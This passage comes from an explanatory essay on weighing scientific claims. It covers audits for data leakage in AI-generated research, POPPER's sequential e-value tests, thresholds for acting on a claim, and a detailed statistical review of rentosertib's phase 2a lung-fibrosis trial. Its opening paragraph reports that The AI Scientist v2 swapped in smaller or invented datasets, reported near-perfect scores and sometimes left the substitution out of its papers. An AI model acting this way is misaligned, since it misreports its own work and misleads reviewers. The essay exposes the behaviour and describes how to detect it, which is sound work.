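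To look for leakage, researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test cases, so a legitimate method could expect to score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported scores of 97% to 100% in four runs. It had replaced the supplied data with smaller or invented datasets, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes did not mention the substitution. A reviewer who can rerun a system could mislabel test cases in the same way to give a task a known maximum score.

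For each fault, Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to audit 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. The model's accuracy on data leakage was 45.5%, no better than chance, when it had only the paper, and 80% when it also had the logs and code. Across all four faults, adding the logs and code raised accuracy from 51% to 74%.

With the logs and code, the auditor flagged 83% of the projects with leakage and 22% of those without. A clean report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.17 = 4.6 in favour of no leakage. If a claim had a 17% chance of being true beforehand and leakage were the only plausible artefact, a clean report would raise that to 48%. A clean report based on the paper alone has a ratio of 0.44/0.53 = 0.83, so it is not reassuring. These figures may overstate the auditor's accuracy, since the researchers planted the leaks and accidental ones may be harder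 to spot. But newer models may do better than the 2025 model they used.

Authors often don't publish what such an audit needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the execution records or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

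### POPPER's sequential tests

AI systems can also design checks. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. One AI agent proposes a measurable result that should hold if the hypothesis is true, and another analyses data to test it. POPPER then decides whether it has enough evidence or needs another test.

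To avoid the false positives that come from testing until something succeeds, POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. An e-value is like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet. A gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps reinvesting the winnings in fair bets has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars. POPPER can therefore multiply the e-values, stop as soon as the product reaches 10, and still accept at most 10% of false hypotheses, provided that each test is valid and relevant.

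In a published example, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. The figures fit the conversion

e = 0.5/√p

The first test had a p-value of 1.0, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which gives 5.3 and a running product of 2.7. The third produced no p-value, and the published total implies that it counted as another 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which gives 23 and brings the product to about 31. This is above the threshold of 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

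Across three sets of test cases, POPPER accepted 58% to 64% of true hypotheses and 8% to 10% of false ones, so it was six or seven times as likely to accept a true hypothesis as a false one. It performed about as well as nine human specialists and worked almost ten times as fast. The guarantee depends on the tests being relevant, however. When the researchers switched off the component that rejects irrelevant tests, the false positive rate in the interleukin-2 cases rose from 8% to 34%. They also warn that if someone gives POPPER only false hypotheses, everything it accepts will be false.

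POPPER has a more basic limitation for the 50-fold claim. The researchers created the false hypotheses by scrambling real data, so the ratio of 6 or 7 measures how well POPPER guards against chance patterns, and chance accounts for only 0.2% of the probability here. Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER, as built, only analyses existing databases. If the glowing additive has corrupted every reading, no series of tests on those readings can reveal it. Huang and colleagues say the method could in principle direct laboratory experiments. A version that called for weighing the product would be much more useful to this reviewer.

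### From a probability to a decision

A probability doesn't by itself tell anyone what to do. Acting on a claim makes sense when

probability × benefit > (1 − probability) × harm

Here the probability is the chance that the effect is real, the benefit is the good that acting does if the effect is real, and the harm is the damage acting does if it isn't. Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies acting, harm/(benefit + harm). This threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so each row of the next table can use its own units.

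Suppose the 50-fold procedure makes a protein medicine. An independent replication costs $50,000, and confirming a real gain would be worth $1 million after that cost, a ratio of 20 to 1. Suppose also that publishing the gain as established would help other laboratories as much if it is real as it would hurt them, through wasted time, if it isn't. Patients who already have a reliable supply of the medicine would gain little from the new product, and it could hurt them badly if the instrument measured something other than the protein.

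| Decision | Benefit if real | Harm if not | Act above | At 17% | At 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund an independent replication | 20 | 1 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the gain as established | 1 | 1 | 50% | No | Yes |
| Give the product to patients with a safe alternative | 1 | 9 | 90% | No | No |

A funder who says yes at 17% and a journal editor who says no can therefore agree completely about the evidence. At 78%, the editor should accept the paper, but a doctor should still wait.

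A paper's wording can affect whether it should be published, because a clear label such as "unconfirmed" can reduce the harm done if the effect isn't real. If the label cuts that harm to a tenth, the probability that the effect is real needs to exceed only 9%, rather than 50%, to justify publication, so 17% is enough. This works only if readers take the label seriously.

The thresholds also depend on what happens to people who go without treatment. Leonard Thompson was close to death when doctors first gave him pancreatic extract, which had roughly a 15% chance of working. If the possible benefit was ten times the possible harm, the threshold for treating him was 1/11, or about 9%, so treating him was the right decision even though the extract would probably fail.

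### The cost of waiting

Asking for one more check feels safe, but it delays the benefit if the effect is real. Suppose a treatment has a 17% chance of working, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1. The average value of treating patients immediately is

0.17 × 10 − 0.83 × 1 = 0.87

If doctors wait for the independent check and treat only after a pass, they lose the 10% of real effects that fail it but avoid most of the harm:

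0.17 × 0.90 × 10 − 0.83 × 0.05 × 1 = 1.49

Waiting is better if the delay loses less than about 40% of the benefit. A week's wait for a laboratory test will seldom lose that much, but a two-year wait could lose far more if the patients are dying. In that case the doctors should treat now and collect the evidence as they go, preferably in a randomised trial.

A reviewer who demands another check should say how long it will take and which decision it could change. If no result would change the decision, the check only adds delay.

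### Wording the verdict

Eigner and colleagues propose matching the wording of a verdict to the kind of evidence. They reserve "proved" for a general proof or an exact certificate, and use "checked on examples" when a tool has tested only some cases. They also allow "undecided" as a verdict. Verdicts on laboratory claims need the same care. "Repeated three times on the original instrument" is more informative than "replicated". "Probably an artefact" is fairer than "false" when there is still a one in six chance that the effect is real.

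The reviewer should also set the pass mark before anyone runs the check. Otherwise the authors may present a statistically significant 1.3-fold gain as confirmation of a 50-fold one, or a critic may call a 30-fold gain a failure. Before any independent check, a verdict on the example could read as follows.

> The manuscript reports a 50-fold increase in yield, measured by fluorescence in one laboratory. The true change is probably less than twofold. The chance of a real gain of at least tenfold is about 17% (2% to 67%, depending on how common such gains are in this field). The chance that a fault in measurement, data or code produced the figure is about 83% (33% to 98%). Further repeats on the same instrument would not change these estimates. The evidence justifies funding an independent replication and publishing the result as unconfirmed, with complete logs and code, but not presenting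 the gain as established or giving the product to patients. If another laboratory, using its own equipment, materials and analysis, weighs the purified product and finds at least a tenfold gain, the chance of a real large effect will rise to about 78%, and I will support publishing it as established. If the gain is smaller, that chance will fall to about 2%, and the authors should withdraw the 50-fold claim, though a smaller confirmed gain may be worth publishing separately.

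## A complete review of one claim

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI software to identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. People ran the clinical trials in the usual way. In the first trial to report results in patients, the group on the highest once-daily dose gained lung capacity on average, whereas existing drugs only slow its loss.

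### Lung capacity and existing drugs

*New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial, puts average survival at three to four years after diagnosis. Doctors track the disease by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air a person can blow out after the deepest possible breath.

Untreated patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis lose roughly 200 mL of forced vital capacity (FVC) a year. ReachMD reports that in a recent trial of inhaled treprostinil, the median loss over 52 weeks was 196 mL on placebo and 43 mL on the drug. MIMS's *Inhaled treprostinil confers benefit in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* gives a difference of 112 mL between drug and placebo across two such trials (95% confidence interval 80 to 144). The older drugs also slow the loss. *Pirfenidone for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a meta-analysis, found that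 pirfenidone cut the risk of an FVC change of more than 10% by about a third (relative risk 0.63).

A loss of 200 mL a year is 46 mL in 12 weeks. If the benefit builds up evenly, a drug that stopped the disease completely would be 46 mL ahead of placebo by then, and one that halved the loss would be 23 mL ahead.

### The phase 2a trial

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* summarises the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals to rentosertib at 30 mg once a day (18 patients), 30 mg twice a day (18) or 60 mg once a day (18), or to placebo (17). About half were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking rentosertib.

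After 12 weeks, average FVC had risen by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg once-daily group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fallen by 20.3 mL on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is 118.7 mL, about what treprostinil achieved in a year. The width of a 95% interval is roughly 3.92 standard errors, which gives the rest:

standard error at 60 mg = (185.9 − 10.9)/3.92 = 44.6 mL

standard error on placebo = (75.6 + 116.1)/3.92 = 48.9 mL

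standard error of the difference = √(44.6² + 48.9²) = 66.2 mL

z-value = 118.7/66.2 = 1.79

The p-value is 0.07, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −11 to 248 mL. For groups this small, statisticians often use a multiplier slightly above 1.96. If the published intervals were calculated with one, the p-value would be about 0.06.

The rise within the 60 mg group is significant, but only the comparison with placebo can separate the drug's effect from everything else that changed. Later articles obscure this distinction. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review, describes the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant gain "versus placebo". *ERS Congress 2025*, a conference report, gives the gain as 188 mL.

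The claim is unusual because FVC rose at all, but the effect is not very large statistically. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 195 mL, so the standardised difference is 0.6, and a randomly chosen patient on the top dose would do better than one on placebo about 67% of the time.

### How many results there were to choose from

Syfrah's *NCT05938920* (2023), a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists only one primary outcome, the share of patients with at least one adverse event. Statements that the trial met its primary endpoint are therefore about safety. All four secondary outcomes measured the change in FVC, either absolute or relative, and either in litres or as a percentage of the value predicted for a healthy person. Because all four express the same measurement, having several adds little to the chance of a lucky result.

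Picking the best of three doses exaggerates the effect further. If all three worked equally well, or not at all, the highest of the three group averages would typically be 0.85 standard errors, or 38 mL, too high. A Bonferroni correction for three doses raises the p-value to 0.22, but this is somewhat too strict because researchers usually expect the highest dose to do best.

Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* calls the improvement in FVC dose-dependent, with the largest gain at 60 mg once a day. But 30 mg twice a day is also 60 mg a day, so the total daily dose can't explain a difference between those two groups. All three doses are compared with the same 17 placebo patients, so an error in that group affects every comparison.

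### One placebo patient

Such an error probably occurred. BioSpace's *Insilico Aces Second Mid-Stage IPF Trial in a Row* reports the company's first figures, from November 2024, in which the placebo group lost 62.3 mL and the 60 mg group gained 98.4 mL. The later paper gives the same gain for the 60 mg group but a placebo loss of 20.3 mL. It also includes an analysis that excludes two patients, one on placebo and one on 30 mg once a day, whose FVC differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment.

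Leaving out that placebo patient would explain the discrepancy. Seventeen patients averaging −20.3 mL have a total change of −345 mL, and sixteen averaging −62.3 mL have a total of −997 mL. The seventeenth patient's FVC must then have risen by about 652 mL. A patient with this disease is unlikely to gain that much on placebo in 12 weeks, so the starting measurement was probably far too low.

Excluding this patient makes the trial's result look strong instead of suggestive. The difference grows from 118.7 to 160.7 mL, the placebo group's standard error falls to about 27 mL, and the z-value rises to about 3.1 (p = 0.002).

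There is a good case for leaving the patient out, and the company deserves credit for using the less flattering figure in the paper's main result. But the comparison is still hard to trust. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 189 mL in the 60 mg group and about 107 mL among the 16 remaining placebo patients. Patients may have responded very differently to the drug, or the 60 mg group may contain mismeasured starting values that fell short of the 600 mL cut-off. A single starting value 500 mL too low would raise that group's average by 28 mL.

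A referee should ask when the investigators chose the cut-off, and whether they knew by then who was taking the drug. It would also help to repeat the analysis using the average of each patient's screening and baseline measurements as the starting value. Outsiders can't do this because, according to the registry entry, the company will not share individual patients' data.

### Earlier drugs for the same disease

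The best reference class is IPF drugs that looked promising in a placebo-controlled phase 2 trial and then went into a larger trial. People tested rentosertib in the usual way, so the track record of human-led research deserves a high weight. Points in the table are percentage points of predicted FVC.

| Drug | Phase 2 change in FVC, drug against placebo | Larger trial or trials | Benefit confirmed? |
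|---|---|---|---|
| Nintedanib | −60 against −190 mL in a year | −115 against −240 mL, and −114 against −207 mL | Yes |
| Nerandomilast | +6 against −82 mL in 12 weeks, without other IPF drugs | −115 against −184 mL | Yes |
| Admilparant | −1.2 against −2.7 points in 26 weeks | Lower dose significant, higher dose not | Partly |
| Ziritaxestat | +25 against −70 mL in 12 weeks | −125 against −147 mL, and −174 against −176 mL | No |
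| Pamrevlumab | −2.9 against −7.2 points in 48 weeks | −260 against −330 mL, not significant | No |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | −2.5 against −4.8 points in 28 weeks | −215 against −236 mL | No |
| Bexotegrast | Smaller loss than placebo in 12 weeks | Stopped in 2025 over safety | No |

If admilparant counts as a success, larger trials confirmed three of the seven, or 43%. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 75%. The list is also incomplete and probably favours drugs that attracted attention.

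Ziritaxestat is the most worrying precedent. Its phase 2 trial also lasted 12 weeks and showed a gain on the drug and a loss on placebo, a difference of 95 mL, though it had only 23 patients. The two phase 3 trials, with about 1,300 patients in total, found practically no benefit. The sponsors stopped them early, and more patients died on the higher dose than on placebo.

Nerandomilast is more encouraging. It appeared to stabilise FVC in its phase 2 trial of 147 patients (AJMC, 2024). In the phase 3 trial of 1,177 patients (AJMC, 2025), it significantly slowed the loss of FVC, and American regulators approved it in October 2025. But patients on the drug in phase 3 still lost an average of 115 mL over a year, whereas those in phase 2 had a small average gain. No drug in the table is known to have produced an average gain in phase 3.

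Admilparant's phase 2 evidence was about as strong as rentosertib's. Johnson (2026), in *ALOFT-IPF*, reports a difference of 1.4 points (95% interval −0.1 to 3.0), which implies a z-value of about 1.8. In October 2026 admilparant's maker announced that the 60 mg dose had met the main goal of the phase 3 trial and the 120 mg dose had not, but it did not publish the size of either effect. A phase 2 result that narrowly misses significance can therefore come from a drug that works.

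Twelve weeks may also be too short. HCPLive (2026) reports on a 26-week trial of pamufetinib in 243 patients with scarring lung diseases, most of them with IPF. The 100 mg dose held back the loss of FVC until week 10, but the effect reversed between weeks 16 and 26, after a 12-week trial would have ended. By week 26, patients on that dose were losing FVC faster than the control group.

### The shrunken estimate

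A sceptic might use a normal prior centred on zero, with 95% of true 12-week effects no larger than the 46 mL gained by stopping the disease. The prior spread is then 46/1.96 = 23.5 mL, and the share kept is

23.5²/(23.5² + 66.2²) = 0.11

The estimate falls from 118.7 to 13 mL, which is still more than a quarter of the expected loss. But the sceptic may be wrong to assume that benefit builds up evenly, because nerandomilast's lead over placebo was about as large after 12 weeks in phase 2 as after a year in phase 3. A Cauchy prior whose middle half covers the same range allows for an occasional much larger effect. The third row of the table uses the heavy-tailed distribution that van Zwet and colleagues estimated from the Cochrane trials.

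| Prior | Estimate with all patients (reported: 118.7 mL) | Estimate without the placebo patient (reported: 160.7 mL) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, normal | 13 mL | 27 mL |
| Cauchy with the same middle half | 32 mL | 101 mL |
| Cochrane distribution | 73 mL | 119 mL |

The Cochrane figures are probably too high, because one standard error here is larger than the entire loss expected in 12 weeks. With the Cauchy prior, removing one patient triples the estimate, because the prior's heavy tail shrinks the estimate much less at a z-value as high as 3.1. A reviewer who wants a more precise answer would learn more from that patient's records than from further argument about priors.

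### Luck, artefact or a large effect

The result could be wrong without anyone having cheated. FVC depends on how hard the patient blows and how well a technician coaches, and two of the 71 patients had implausible starting values. Some patients may also have guessed from side effects that they were on the drug. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* lists diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, each at 14.8%, which would be 8 of the 54 treated patients. But most treated patients had neither, and a badly calibrated instrument at one hospital would not systematically favour the 60 mg group.

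In the next calculation, a large effect is one that exceeds 46 mL at 12 weeks. The priors are judgements. The 5% for a large effect lies between the 2.5% under the sceptical prior and the 11% under the Cauchy prior. For simplicity, modest effects are set at 20 mL and large ones at 100 mL, and a fault is assumed to be half as likely as a large effect to produce the reported difference.

| Explanation | Prior | Posterior, all patients | Posterior without the placebo patient |
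|---|---|---|---|
| Modest or no effect, inflated by luck | 90% | 80% | 38% |
| Real large effect | 5% | 13% | 41% |
| Artefact | 5% | 7% | 21% |

With all patients included, the main alternative to a real large effect is chance. Testing more patients would therefore help, unlike running more samples in the example of the 50-fold gain in yield.

The rentosertib result has few of the features that made the insulin and imatinib results convincing. IPF worsens steadily, so a lasting gain would stand out, but the variation between patients over 12 weeks was about four times the expected loss of FVC. If changes in FVC in the 60 mg group followed a normal distribution, about 30% of its patients lost FVC, whereas nearly every chronic-phase patient on an adequate dose of imatinib responded. The trial did not test whether the benefit disappears when patients stop the drug.

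The evidence about the cause is promising but weaker than for imatinib. Insilico Medicine reports that COL1A1, a blood protein linked to scar tissue, fell most in the 60 mg group and fell further in patients whose FVC improved more. This result doesn't depend on a breathing test, so it makes some biological effect more likely. But it was an exploratory result from a search through many proteins, and it can't establish how much lung capacity patients gained.

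No separate result appears to have been published yet. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives a planned enrolment of 60 patients for the company's second phase 2a trial, in the United States. The later registry entry, Syfrah's *NCT05975983* (2023), gives a target of 40 and an expected completion date of February 2026. With 20 patients in each group and the same variation, the standard error would be about 60 mL. Even if the drug stopped the disease, the trial would have only about a one in eight chance of a significant result, so a negative result should hardly change anyone's view.

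### A verdict before phase 3

Judging by the record of earlier drugs, rentosertib has about a 45% chance of slowing the disease at all. By the calculation above, its chance of stopping or reversing the loss is between 13% and 41%. A figure near the lower end is more reasonable, because no earlier drug has kept an average gain in a large trial.

> The trial reports that the change in forced vital capacity (FVC) after 12 weeks was 119 mL greater on 60 mg of rentosertib than on placebo (95% interval −11 to 248, 35 patients). The true difference is probably between 15 and 100 mL, and the result depends heavily on one placebo patient with a doubtful starting measurement. I think there is about a 15% chance (5% to 40%) that the drug stops or reverses the loss of lung capacity, a 30% chance that it slows the loss about as well as existing drugs, and a 55% chance that it has little or no benefit.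 The result justifies a phase 3 trial, but not prescribing the drug outside trials, since patients have approved alternatives, or telling patients that it restores lung function.

### What phase 3 would have to show

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose of the phase 3 trial on 9 September. According to McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, the trial compares rentosertib with placebo over 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The main outcome is the annual rate of FVC decline, and the most important secondary outcome is the time until the disease first progresses.

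If the groups are equal in size and yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 270 mL, which is typical of such trials, the standard error of the difference will be about 30 mL. A true benefit of 100 mL a year would then produce a significant result about nine times in ten, and one as small as nerandomilast's 69 mL about six times in ten. The table starts from the probabilities in the verdict and, for simplicity, includes only true benefits of 0, 100 or 200 mL a year.

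| Difference from placebo after a year | Little or no benefit | Slows the loss | Stops the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mL | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| 60 mL | 38% | 62% | under 1% |
| 100 mL | 1% | 99% | under 1% |
| 200 mL | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

A difference of 100 mL would benefit patients and probably be enough for approval. But people on rentosertib would still lose about 100 mL a year, so the phase 3 trial could show that the drug works and still refute the claim that it restores lung capacity. More deaths or severe flare-ups on the drug would count against it regardless of its effect on FVC, as they did for ziritaxestat.

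The trial can also retest the original claim directly if it measures FVC at week 12, as trials of this kind usually do. With 160 patients in each group, the standard error would be about 22 mL. A difference near 119 mL, more than five standard errors from zero, would show that the phase 2 figure was about right, even if the benefit later faded. A difference near 20 mL would show that luck or faulty measurement had produced most of the phase 2 figure.
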